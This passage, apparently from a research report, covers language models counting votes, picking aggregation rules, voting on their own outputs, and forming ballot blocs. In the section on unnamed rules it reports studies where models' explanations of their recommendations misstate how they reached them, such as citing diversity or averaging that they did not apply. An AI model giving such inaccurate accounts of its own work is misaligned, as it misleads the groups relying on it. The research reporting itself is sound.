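| Llama 3 8B | 45.0 | 36.5 | 32.2 | 45.9 |

Reading the ballots helped the two GPT models, but they still scored slightly below a formula that needs almost no computation. Across all eight models and three sets of questions, the extra copy of the model beat the best ranking-based formula in only four of 24 cases, and never by more than one point.

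GPT-3.5 answered 61 per cent of the questions correctly on its own, but only 37 per cent after reading random votes. The test measures more than counting, because the extra copy of the model had its own opinion on the question as well as the ballots. A model that aggregates other people's votes may likewise mix in its own opinion, which in effect gives it a vote.

### Models that count

Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, tested counting more directly. They made up 1,000 groups of two to eight people, each of whom had rated between 5 and 50 options, and told four small models which rule to apply, such as choosing the option with the highest total rating. The best model, Phi-4, was nearly perfect with up to 80 ratings, but all four did worse with 100 or more.

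The layout of the ratings made a large difference. With 50 options, Phi-4 found a correct winner this often:

| Number of ratings | Ratings grouped by option | Ratings grouped by person |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74% | 59% |
| 200 | 53% | 24% |
| 400 | 40% | 16% |

Grouping by person probably makes the task harder because the model has to collect each option's ratings from several places. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised Phi-4's accuracy on the 50-option groups from 57 to 85 per cent.

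When several options tied, the scoring required a model to name only one of them and did not penalize extra options. The study therefore gives no evidence on whether models can apply a tie-break. The lenient scoring may also have raised Mistral's score, because the model listed 3.8 options on average when the correct lists averaged 2.9.

The three newer models that Du tested made no mistakes in 1,500 trials when told which rule to use, but each trial involved only ten ratings, and Phi-4 was also nearly perfect at that size. Current models would probably handle 400 ratings far better than Phi-4 did, especially if they could run code, but Du did not test this.

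Dividing a budget is harder because the model also has to stay within a spending limit. Damle and Faltings (2025), in *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, gave three open models the votes of about 75 people on 10 or 20 projects. Even when the models received the votes as numbers and had a step-by-step procedure to follow, they gave a properly formatted answer within budget only 80 per cent of the time on average.

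One reply selected five projects costing about $816,000, although the budget was $500,000. Its written reasoning included a correction for the overspending that cut the list to three projects, but the final answer still contained all five. A program can catch that error by adding up the costs. Another reply stopped after spending $137,000 because the next project supposedly exceeded the budget, although $363,000 was left. Only a full recount would reveal this mistake, because the total is within budget.

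An unclear rule may have caused part of the trouble. Damle and Faltings say that the second reply also took projects in the wrong order. The prompt's rule was to start with the project offering the most benefit for its cost, with benefit described as voter approvals. The model started with an $8,000 project that had 38 votes. The order that Damle and Faltings treat as correct starts with a $27,000 project that had 48 votes, and so fewer votes per dollar. The model's first choice fits a reasonable reading of the prompt, but its third choice was wrong under either reading.

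In another version of the test, the models saw only the voters' age, sex and education. Their choices achieved 68 per cent of the benefit that a simple greedy program achieved using the votes, compared with 67 per cent when the models also saw the votes. Damle and Faltings take this as evidence that models can infer what people want. It could also mean that the models made poor use of the votes, which would be a serious fault in an aggregator.

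### When nobody names the rule

Someone who asks a chatbot for a restaurant to suit four friends rarely says how to combine their preferences. In *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025) gave four small models ratings from made-up groups and asked for ten recommendations and an explanation. Three of the models produced recommendations closest to a ranking by total rating. Gemma 3's were slightly closer to a rule that picks the items with the highest individual ratings, even if only one person rated them that highly.

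The models' explanations did not reliably describe what they had done. Between 74 and 84 per cent of Gemma 3's explanations mentioned averaging, which would give the same order as adding up the ratings because everyone had rated everything. With 75 items, 64 per cent of Mistral's explanations mentioned diversity, though the items had only numbered labels and ratings. With 25 items, 76 per cent of Llama's explanations mentioned popularity without defining it. A group that reads such an explanation may still not know which rule decided the result.

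Newer models also differ when they have to choose a rule themselves. In one of Du's cases, two users give option C ratings of 1 and 9, and both give option D a 4. C has the higher total, while D has the higher minimum. When the users let the model decide how to combine their ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus chose C and Claude Sonnet 5 chose D.

Even a single model did not follow one rule consistently. When nobody specified a rule, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the option with the higher total 95.5 per cent of the time for made-up ratings, but only 55.6 per cent of the time for real film ratings. Rerunning an identical prompt changed the choice in 8 per cent of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10 per cent for Qwen and 20 per cent for Claude. Two groups with the same preferences could therefore get different results by chance, which naming the rule would prevent.

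### Neural networks trained to pick winners

A developer could also train a neural network on examples of ballots and winners. Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2025), in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, did this with small networks, which were not language models. The networks learned from elections with up to 77 voters and seven options, labelled with the winners under plurality, the Borda count or Copeland's rule. The researchers then tested them against several conditions, including these:

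- Anonymity: exchanging ballots between voters does not change the winner.
- Neutrality: if the options swap names, the winner's name changes accordingly.
- The Pareto principle: an option cannot win if every voter prefers the same other option to it.
- The Condorcet principle: if there is a Condorcet winner, no other option wins.

All three voting rules meet the first three conditions in every election. The networks named the right winners with high accuracy, but they often broke anonymity, meaning the result could depend on whose ballot was listed first. They did better on the other conditions.

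A network can be highly accurate and still violate anonymity often, because the anonymity test is stricter. Accuracy is measured on one arrangement of the ballots, while the anonymity test shuffles them 50 times and counts any change in the result as a violation. A network that is right 95 per cent of the time, with errors that are independent from one arrangement to the next, would get the original and all 50 shuffles right only about 7 per cent of the time. Real errors probably cluster in close elections, so a real network should do better, but some voters would still have more influence because of their place in the list.

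A network can learn a different rule from the one in its training examples. Hornischer and Terzopoulou describe earlier work by Burka and colleagues on elections with seven voters and three options. A network trained on plurality winners matched plurality in 86 per cent of cases and the Borda count in 95 per cent.

Adding training examples that illustrated the conditions reduced the amount of data the networks needed, but did not make them meet the conditions more often. Building a condition into the network's design worked better. One of the three designs averages its representations of the ballots, so the order of the ballots cannot affect the result. The researchers also trained networks to meet the conditions directly, without copying any existing rule. These networks produced new voting rules that often met the conditions better than known ones.

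Anyone who uses a language model to count votes can use the shuffling test. If the winner changes when the same ballots appear in a different order, the model is not applying the rule, even if its accuracy looks good.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

Developers often train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers. They use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this training a "hidden ballot box" because it combines conflicting judgments as a voting rule would, usually without anyone having chosen the rule.

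Under standard assumptions, that rule is the Borda count, a result that Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, credit to Siththaranjan and colleagues. The Borda count gives an option one point for each option it beats on a ballot. It normally uses rankings, but *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) notes that pairwise comparisons contain enough information to compute it.

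Suppose 100 people compare three answers. Sixty of them rank the answers A, B, C, and forty rank them B, C, A. If everyone compares every pair, the results are:

- A beats B by 60 to 40.
- A beats C by 60 to 40.
- B beats C by 100 to 0.

A wins 120 comparisons in total, B wins 140 and C wins 40. These totals are also the Borda scores, so B comes first, even though 60 per cent of people like A best.

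The usual reward model gives answer *i* a score *r*ᵢ and assumes it beats answer *j* with probability e^*r*ᵢ / (e^*r*ᵢ + e^*r*ⱼ). No three scores can reproduce all the results above, because A's equal margins over B and C would require B and C to have the same score, yet B beats C every time. Training therefore finds the scores that make the observed choices most likely.

With those scores, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against any opponent, so ranking the answers by score must give the same order as ranking them by total wins. Here the scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The reward model predicts that B will beat A 58 per cent of the time, but A won 60 per cent of the comparisons between them.

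This depends on people comparing all pairs equally often. If nobody compared A with C, the only evidence about A would be its win over B, and A would get the highest score. Whoever decides which pairs people see can therefore change the winner without changing anyone's opinion.

Kim and colleagues object that the chatbot may ignore a large minority. If 51 per cent of people prefer one answer and 49 per cent another, a chatbot trained only to maximise the score will always give the first. Developers usually also limit how far training can move the chatbot from its earlier behaviour, which reduces this effect. Kim and colleagues propose that the chatbot's chance of giving an answer should be at least a certain fraction of the share of people who rank it first. Their method also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, and the limit is tighter for smaller groups.

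Pairwise comparisons limit how many people can rank each answer first, though they do not always determine the exact number. Everyone who ranks A first also prefers it to B and to C, so the share who rank A first cannot exceed A's worst result, 60 per cent. By the same reasoning, the limit is 40 per cent for B and zero for C. These limits add up to 100 per cent, so in this example they must be the true shares. A perfectly proportional chatbot would give answer A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent.

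That may be fair if the answers differ in tone or style, but it is a bad way to train a chatbot if A is a correct statement about a medicine and B is a popular mistake. Kim and colleagues include a setting that shifts the result towards an answer that beats every other answer one-on-one, which here is A, but someone still has to decide which questions are matters of taste.

### Leaving the count to code

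For an ordinary vote, the simplest fix is to have models submit ballots and a short program count them. The program applies the same rule and tie-break every time, and anyone with the ballots can repeat the count. If the code is right, this prevents counting and tie-break errors, and the program can also reject invalid ballots. It cannot detect every reversed ranking, or tell when a delegate filled in an approval ballot as if the rule were plurality. People still have to choose the voting rule.

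A group has to decide in advance what to do with invalid ballots. In Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues' benchmark, an invalid ballot leads to the same result as a sincere one, which is possible only because the researchers know the voter's true preferences. Discarding invalid ballots is simple, but some owners would lose more votes than others, since small models in the GEDI study made many more such errors than GPT-4. It is fairer to ask the model for a corrected ballot and to contact the owner if that fails.

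Code also has to settle cases that the written rule leaves unclear. In *Counting by the Book*, Horowitz (2026) wrote a program for Alaska's instant-runoff elections and used the proof checker Lean to prove that it follows a precise statement of the rules. One ballot from 2022 ranked Nick Begich first, second and third, and Sarah Palin fourth. Under Alaska's rules, officials disregard the repeated rankings, and a ballot stops counting after two blank rankings in a row. The rules don't specify whether a disregarded ranking is blank. Under Horowitz's reading, the ballot goes to Palin once Begich is eliminated, but a second program, which reproduces the published results, stops counting it.

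The two programs treated 75 ballots differently across 115 contests, but no winner changed. Horowitz's proof guarantees that the program matches her reading of the law, but not that her reading is correct. The state's software is proprietary, so she had to infer its behaviour from the published ballots and totals.

In Oakland, California, a similar problem did change the announced winner. The counting software had the wrong setting for one kind of mismarked ballot, so in November 2022 officials declared Nick Resnick the winner of a school board seat that Mike Hutchinson had actually won. A group that uses model voters can avoid many such disputes by having its software reject a repeated or missing ranking immediately, so that the model can correct it.

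## Choosing among model outputs by vote

When a vote is meant to find a fact or a working solution rather than to settle what people want, the main risk is that most of the voters are wrong, so that even a correct count returns a wrong answer. Developers hold such votes because several replies combined are often more accurate than one. How much a vote helps depends largely on whether the voters make the same mistakes.

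### Ways to run the vote

The simplest method needs only one model. A program sends it the same question several times, and the model works through the problem anew each time, choosing its words with some randomness. The program takes the final answer from each reply and keeps the most common one. If eight replies to a sum give 42 five times, 40 twice and 44 once, the program returns 42. Researchers call this self-consistency, and it is a plurality vote among replies from one model.

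In *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2025) got more information from each ballot by having models rank the possible answers from most to least likely, much as in the GEDI study. A program then combined eight rankings by instant runoff, the Borda count or reciprocal rank, which gives an answer 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on.

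Reciprocal rank gives more weight to first places than the Borda count does, so the two can choose different answers. Suppose two replies rank three answers in the order A, B, C, a third ranks them B, C, A, and a fourth ranks them C, B, A. B wins under the Borda count, with 5 points to A's 4 and C's 3. A wins under self-consistency and under reciprocal rank, where it gets 2.67 points to B's 2.5.

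On six sets of questions, GPT-3.5 averaged 68.4 per cent accuracy with one reply, 71.4 per cent with self-consistency and 76.7 per cent with the best of the three ranked voting rules. For GPT-4 Turbo the figures were 84.8, 86.9 and 87.4 per cent, so rankings helped the stronger model very little. Most of the extra gain for GPT-3.5 came from two tasks, unscrambling words and working out dates. Rankings also reduced ties. When Llama 3 8B answered common-sense questions, self-consistency tied on 5.1 per cent and reciprocal rank on 2.3 per cent.

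A panel uses different models instead of copies of one model, and each model answers once. In a debate, each model sees the others' answers and reasoning before the vote and may change its own answer. After one or more rounds, a program counts the final answers.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for all these methods goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. In the theorem, an odd number of voters, at least three, choose between two answers, one of them correct. Each voter is right with the same probability *p*, which is more than one half but less than 1, and the voters' errors are independent. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right rises towards certainty as the number of voters grows.

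If fifteen voters are each right 70 per cent of the time, the chance that exactly *k* of them are right is the number of ways to choose *k* voters from 15, times 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(15 − *k*). Adding these chances for *k* from 8 to 15 gives a 95 per cent chance that the majority is right. With three such voters, the chance is 78 per cent.

The theorem also implies that voting lowers accuracy on questions that most voters tend to get wrong. If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of fifteen is right 21 per cent of the time.

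When there are more than two possible answers, a plurality vote can pick the correct one even if most of the votes are wrong. For example, if 40 per cent of replies are correct and the rest are scattered among many wrong answers, the correct answer gets the most votes. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that if the votes are independent and the correct answer is more likely than any other, a plurality vote becomes almost certain to pick it as the number of votes grows.

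All of this assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Language models often learn from similar text and get the same tricky questions wrong, so this assumption usually fails.

### Fifteen votes that count as two

One measure of the harm from correlated votes is the number of independent votes that would be as informative as the group's actual votes. The share of right votes varies from question to question, but it varies less as a group of independent voters grows.

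Let *v* be the variance of one vote's score and *r* the correlation between the scores of any two votes. The variance of the total score for *N* votes has two parts. Each vote contributes *v*, which makes *Nv*. Each vote also varies together with the *N* − 1 others, which adds *N*(*N* − 1)*rv*. Dividing by *N*² turns the total into a share, so the variance of the share of right votes is:

*v* × (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) / *N*

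For *M* independent votes it would be *v*/*M*. The two are equal when:

*M* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) applies this standard formula to teams of models. At *r* = 0.5, fifteen votes count as 15/8, or about 1.9, independent votes. A hundred count as 1.98, and no number of votes can count as more than 1/*r*, which is 2.

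This effective number measures how steady the share of correct votes is. It does not determine how often the majority is correct, because different patterns of shared mistakes can have the same *r*. Calculating the majority's accuracy requires a model of how the mistakes arise.

### The error that remains with endless voters

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a model with one shared factor. On each question, every voter has a hidden score:

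score = √ρ × *W* + √(1 − ρ) × *e*

All voters share the same *W*, but each has its own *e*. Both are random draws from the standard bell curve, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The correlation between two voters' hidden scores is ρ (rho). A voter answers wrongly if its score falls below a cut-off. A very low *W* represents a question that nearly every voter gets wrong, perhaps because of misleading wording or a popular misconception.

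If each voter is wrong 30 per cent of the time, the cut-off is −0.52, because 30 per cent of the bell curve lies below that point. With infinitely many voters, half have an individual part *e* above 0 and half have one below, so the majority is wrong exactly when √ρ × *W* is below −0.52. At ρ = 0.5, √ρ is about 0.71, so the majority is wrong when *W* is below −0.74, which happens on 23 per cent of questions. In general, the majority's error rate with infinitely many voters is Φ(Φ⁻¹(*q*)/√ρ), where *q* is one voter's error rate and Φ(*x*) is the share of the bell curve below *x*.

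| Number of voters | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 22% | 27% |
| 15 | 5% | 24% |
| Endless | 0% | 23% |

At ρ = 0.5, three voters bring nearly half of the possible improvement, and adding more than fifteen brings almost no further gain. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that the same limit applies to even the best possible rule for combining votes on true-or-false questions, if the rule uses only the votes.

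These calculations use two correlations that are easy to confuse. The effective-number formula uses *r*, the observed correlation in whether answers are right or wrong, while the one-factor model uses ρ, the latent correlation between hidden scores. With 30 per cent individual error, a latent correlation of 0.5 produces an observed correlation of only about 0.32, and fifteen votes would be equivalent to about 2.8 independent ones. An observed correlation of 0.5 requires a latent correlation of about 0.72, which raises the limiting error to 27 per cent. Published studies use both measures, so their figures are not directly comparable.

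### How often models share mistakes

Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether evidence supports a claim, whether a maths solution is correct, whether a program works and whether an answer is true or a common misconception. Repeated votes from the same model had a median latent correlation of 1.00, so the majority of three such votes was barely better than a single vote. Pairs of open models from different families had latent correlations of about 0.6 on average. If each model is right 80 per cent of the time and correlations fall within the usual range between families, a majority vote would still have between 21 and 90 per cent of a single model's error, however many models voted.

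The overlap depends on the task. Turkmen and colleagues found that the average latent correlation among the models they tested was 0.55 on medical questions and 0.90 on judging whether film reviews were positive.

Fortuna and Bertalanič explain why copies of one model add so little. Each reply to a question is an independent draw from the same distribution, so with enough draws the winner is the answer the model gives most often. Voting therefore makes the model reliably right when that answer is correct, but removes the chance of a lucky correct reply when it is not. Suppose a model has a 60 per cent chance of being right on each question in half of a yes-or-no set, and a 40 per cent chance on each question in the other half. A single reply is right half the time overall. A vote among a thousand replies is also right half the time, because it gets nearly all of the first half right and nearly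 all of the second half wrong.

They tested 13 open models with teams of up to 30 copies. Going from 2 copies to 30 raised accuracy by at most 1.3 points on any of five question sets. However, their prompt told the models to answer before explaining. The two models that reasoned first anyway gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from a vote among 30 copies, while the others changed by a point or less. Self-consistency therefore seems to need replies that reach their answers by different routes. Raising one model's temperature also made its replies more varied, but the new answers were spread among wrong options and the vote was no more accurate.

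### When the best model beats the panel

Different models share fewer mistakes than copies of one model, but a panel of them also gives weaker models a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3 per cent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right 90.5 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2 also scored higher than the majority answer.

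The main reason was that the models tended to make the same errors. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The 15 models had an average accuracy of about 75 per cent. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 98 per cent of the time.

Manrique and colleagues conclude that consensus cannot make answers more reliable, and that only better models or access to the legal sources can. Their results do not fully support this. The vote was still about ten points better than the average model, and they tested only a vote in which every model counts equally. They also infer that the models collectively know the answer because, for 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right. But if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7 per cent of the time.

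Fortuna and Bertalanič found a similar gap with a panel of five open models, which they picked because it voted well on other questions. The panel's vote scored 83.2 per cent, far above its members' average of 61.0 per cent but below its best member's 86.8 per cent. The vote came second in all ten repetitions of the test.

A panel of models that fail on different questions can be slightly more accurate than the best single model. Turkmen and colleagues had 12 models judge whether answers to medical questions were true or false. A panel of the five most accurate had an error rate of 17.0 per cent, about the same as the best model alone. The four most accurate all came from OpenAI. A panel that kept two of these and added strong models from Alibaba, Moonshot and Google lowered the error rate to 16.3 per cent. A method that avoided similar models more strictly included much weaker ones, and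 its error rate stayed around 17.3 per cent.

Panels do better when the answer is a quantity, because estimates that are too high can offset ones that are too low. Wrong answers in a multiple-choice vote cannot cancel out this way. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked five small models for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. The average of the five was typically still off by a factor of about 28, but the best single model was off by a factor of about 63.

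### One vote per family

Panels often include several versions of one model. If five models from one family answer "red" while three models from three other families answer "blue", red wins an equal vote by 5 to 3. If each family first settles on one answer, blue wins by 3 to 1. (In contests of preference, ballots that move together form blocs, which cause other problems.)

In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested this idea on 17 models that answer questions about images, drawn from eight families. The observed correlation between two models' scores averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. On the main test, the 17 models were equivalent to 2.86 independent voters by a measure based on the whole pattern of correlations. The simpler formula above gives fewer than two.

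The method holds a vote within each family and then another between the families. At both stages, a voter that is right with probability *p* gets the weight log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A model that is right 90 per cent of the time therefore counts about five times as much as one that is right 60 per cent.

Family voting scored 26 per cent on questions where the best model was right and the majority was wrong. An ordinary weighted vote scored zero on them, which is almost guaranteed when the majority is wrong. These questions made up only 2.5 per cent of the main test. Family voting also lost 1.5 points on the 48 per cent of the test where both the best model and the majority were right. The gain added about 0.65 points to the overall score and the loss removed about 0.7, so they roughly cancelled.

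Bugaud raised accuracy on the main test from 86.7 to 87.2 per cent by giving stronger families even more weight. But this lost 0.6 points on questions about text in images, because the largest family included the models best at reading text and some models in other families were right less than half the time. A milder correction, which only partly reduces the weight of large families, gained 0.2 to 0.3 points on all three tests. The largest gains, from 0.6 to 2.5 points, came from a small program trained on questions with known answers to identify which candidate outputs to trust.

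A model's family is also an imperfect guide to its mistakes. On the Colombian questions, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models generally clustered by ability. Li and Hai found no clear link between family and shared errors on bad cases after controlling for ability and task type. Measuring which models fail together is safer than inferring it from who made them.

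### How many votes to require

A group that votes on whether to accept something need not use a majority. Li and Hai study rules that accept a proposal if at least *k* of *n* voters approve. Consider five models that review computer programs. Each approves 80 per cent of good programs and 25 per cent of bad ones, and their errors are independent:

| Approvals required | Good programs accepted | Bad programs accepted |
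|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 10.4% |
| 4 of 5 | 73.7% | 1.6% |
| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | 0.1% |

The best threshold depends on how harmful it is to accept a bad program compared with rejecting a good one. If the two mistakes are equally harmful and good and bad programs are equally common, requiring three approvals is best. If accepting a bad program is four times as harmful as rejecting a good one, requiring four is best.

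Shared errors weaken the protection of a strict voting rule. If the five reviewers always voted alike, requiring a unanimous vote would still let through 25 per cent of bad programs, the same as a single reviewer.

Li and Hai measured each model's error rates and correlations on half of their questions, used them to choose thresholds, and tested the thresholds on the other half. They scored each committee by its losses from both kinds of mistake, under several weightings of the two. Majority rule had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the threshold to fit the weighting, while treating errors as independent, lowered the loss to 52.50. Taking shared errors into account lowered it to 50.77.

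More than four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from considering which mistake is worse. A group can do that without estimating correlations, but it still needs some questions with known answers to measure how often its models wrongly approve and wrongly reject.

### Debate before the vote

Discussion might help voters find mistakes they share. Choi and colleagues tested this by comparing several forms of debate among five copies of a model with a vote on the copies' first answers, using seven sets of questions. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

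| Model | One copy | Best form of debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 69.9 | 72.4 |

The debates also ended in a vote, so the last two columns differ only in whether the copies held a discussion first. On average, debate did better than a single copy but worse than a vote without discussion, which also took fewer calls to the model. Longer debates did worse than short ones.

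Qwen's average depends heavily on simple arithmetic, where the vote was right 99 per cent of the time and the best debate 84 per cent. Without that task, the vote averages 73.2 per cent and the best debate 73.4 per cent. With Qwen, debate beat voting by two to three percentage points on medical and common-sense questions. With Llama, the vote stays ahead by about two points even without arithmetic.

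Choi and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with a model in which agents learn by counting each other's answers. An agent's belief is like an urn that holds, say, six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back, so it is right 60 per cent of the time. In each round it adds a matching ball for every answer it sees. If it sees five answers from agents that are also right 60 per cent of the time, it adds, on average, three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one. Nine of the 15 balls are then for the right answer, which is still 60 per cent.

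A particular debate can drift towards the truth or away from it, but on average the belief stays the same. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it sees. This holds, for example, when identical agents all see one another's answers.

Debate can remove the benefit of voting. Five independent agents that are each right 60 per cent of the time reach a correct majority answer 68 per cent of the time. If discussion brings all five to the same answer without making any of them more accurate, the group is right only 60 per cent of the time.

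The argument is weak in assuming that agents count answers without judging the reasons for them. A real model might detect an error in another's working, which would help right answers spread more easily than wrong ones. The experiments showed little sign of this, as the copies' average accuracy hardly changed from round to round. But when the researchers used the known answers to stop copies from abandoning a right answer, Qwen's accuracy rose to between 82 and 84 per cent, so copies had often reached right answers during the debates and then dropped them. A practical version that doesn't need the known answers, in which copies tend to stick with the majority's answer, reached about 76 per cent, no better than the plain vote.

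Fortuna and Bertalanič found a large gain when copies of a model revised their answers. On school maths problems, the accuracy of teams of five rose from 34 to 62 per cent after two rounds of revision. The gain was almost the same with one other copy as with 29, so it hardly depended on the number of opinions. The models had to answer before reasoning in the first round, so revision may have helped mainly by giving them a chance to reason. The study did not test a single copy revising its own answer, which would show how much the other copies contribute.

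Most of these models were small, and a stronger one may be better at recognising a good argument. Choi and colleagues also tested a larger, 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on two sets of questions. Its best debate results matched the vote on one set and were slightly worse on the other.

### Overturning a wrong majority

A minority is sometimes right, so a group could try to detect when to follow it. In He, Qiao and colleagues' *Minority Sentinel* (2026), GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions for two rounds. They ended split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone model was right on 175 of these. Always following the minority would have lowered accuracy by 19 points.

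The researchers trained a small classifier, not a language model, to predict when the minority is right. It used 22 facts about each debate, such as who changed position, how often other models endorsed each side's reasoning and how GPT-4o rated the arguments. It overturned 48 majorities, 39 correctly and nine wrongly, which raised accuracy by 1.71 percentage points, from 74.3 to about 76 per cent.

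When GPT-4o read the debates and decided, it corrected more wrong majorities (70) but also overturned 94 correct ones, which lowered accuracy by 1.37 points. This is probably in part because GPT-4o has many of the same blind spots as the models it was judging. The classifier succeeded partly because it rarely overruled the majority.

The classifier's gain may be smaller on new questions, because the researchers chose a different confidence level for each of the six question sets using the same predictions on which they reported results. The best single level for all six sets gave a gain of 1.08 points. The classifier also needs past debates on questions with known answers, which a group may not have.

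*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) avoids that requirement. It divides 128 replies from one small model into 16 groups. A group whose replies agree keeps most of its vote, while a divided group passes more of its vote to groups with similar reasoning. This raised accuracy from 40.7 to 42.2 per cent on about 12,000 questions. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds the step where the replies' reasoning diverges and has a specially trained model judge the competing steps. Across four systems of cooperating models, this beat majority voting by an average of about 3.2 points, while an ordinary model judge did no better than majority voting.

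### When to vote, and what agreement proves

A vote is a sensible default when nobody knows which model is best for a task. In both the Colombian test and the five-model panel, it did much better than picking a model at random. Self-consistency is also worth trying when a model reasons its way to an answer and gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. But if a trial on similar questions shows that one model is clearly more accurate than the others, using that model alone is safer and needs only one call instead of fifteen. The trial should also include the panel, because a well-chosen panel may still do better than the best single model.

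When people can check answers directly, for example by running a program against tests, it is better to check the candidate outputs than to vote on them, since only one needs to be correct. On the school maths problems, at least one of 30 copies was right 54 per cent of the time, while the vote's accuracy stayed at about 34 per cent.

Without such a check, people may treat agreement as proof. If true and false claims are equally common, and fifteen models that are each right 70 per cent of the time all label a claim true, the odds that it is true depend on how correlated their errors are. If the errors are independent, the odds are about 330,000 to 1. In the one-factor model with a latent correlation of 0.5, they are only about 14 to 1. If all fifteen are in effect copies of one model, the odds are 7 to 3, the same as for a single vote.

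Fourteen to one is still useful evidence, and unanimity among the models in the Colombian test was at least that strong. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five, so a unanimous answer was right at least 95 per cent of the time. It would still be a mistake to treat such an answer as nearly certain just because 15 models gave it.

Li and Hai show that a unanimous vote can be worse evidence than a divided one when voters' errors are more closely linked on bad cases than on good ones. For example, five reviewers might each independently approve 80 per cent of good programs, while a quarter of bad programs contain a hidden fault that all five miss, and all five reject the rest. All five then approve 33 per cent of good programs and 25 per cent of bad ones. If good and bad programs are equally common, a program with five approvals has a 57 per cent chance of being good.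 A program with four approvals and one rejection is certain to be good, because the reviewers never disagree about a bad one.

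## How blocs of model ballots and outside interference change results

Shared errors matter most when models vote on a question of fact. When a vote decides what a group wants, blocs of ballots cause a different problem. The ballots in a bloc change together because they share a source, which may be one model, one owner or one instruction, and that source has far more influence than an ordinary voter.

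### When a ballot is decisive

A ballot is decisive if changing it would change the result. If A beats B by 300 votes, no single ballot is decisive. Neither is a bloc of 100 votes for A, because switching all 100 to B would still leave A ahead by 100. With two options, a bloc is decisive when the margin among all the other voters is smaller than the bloc.

Suppose 10,000 voters choose between two options. A bloc of 100 all vote the same way, and the other 9,900 each choose as if by tossing a fair coin. The margin among those 9,900 has a standard deviation of √9,900, or about 99.5 votes. It is below 100 about 68 per cent of the time, so a bloc with 1 per cent of the votes decides the result that often, compared with about 0.8 per cent of the time for a single independent voter.

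A hundred independent voters have much less influence than the bloc because their votes partly cancel out. A typical split might be 55 to 45, which moves the margin by ten votes, while the bloc moves it by 100. In larger electorates, a bloc needs an even smaller share of the votes to have the same influence. Among a million coin-tossing voters, a bloc of 1,000, or 0.1 per cent of the votes, would also decide about 68 per cent of elections.

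If three delegates on a board of nine always voted alike and the other six members tossed coins, the three would decide 78 per cent of the votes. On a board of nine without a bloc, a single independent member would decide 27 per cent.

All of these figures depend heavily on how evenly the other voters are divided. With 10,000 voters, the chances are:

| Support for A among the other voters | Bloc of 100 decides | One voter decides |
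|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68% | 0.8% |
| Unknown, anywhere from 45% to 55% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 52% | 0.1% | 0.0003% |

At 52 per cent, A leads by an average of 396 votes among the other voters, so the bloc rarely changes the result. The middle row is more realistic for a close contest because nobody knows the exact split beforehand. The 68 per cent is therefore a worst case for a bloc of this size.

The model also leaves out other blocs. Voters follow parties, families and newspapers, so a second bloc of 100 could cancel the first. Some people might turn out or change their vote because they notice a bloc. The calculation gives the chance that the bloc could change the result, not the chance that the new result would be worse.

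### Blocs that nobody planned

Model ballots can form a bloc without anyone coordinating them. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 voters use delegates that run on the same model, and one in ten of those 1,000 has never said anything about the question. If the model fills in the missing view the same way each time, 100 ballots will go the same way. Each ballot looks normal on its own, and even the model's developer may not know that they form a bloc.

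Models do have such defaults. All five assistants tested in Spain favoured the Socialists, and most of the Habermolt agents in one discussion opened with the same phrase.

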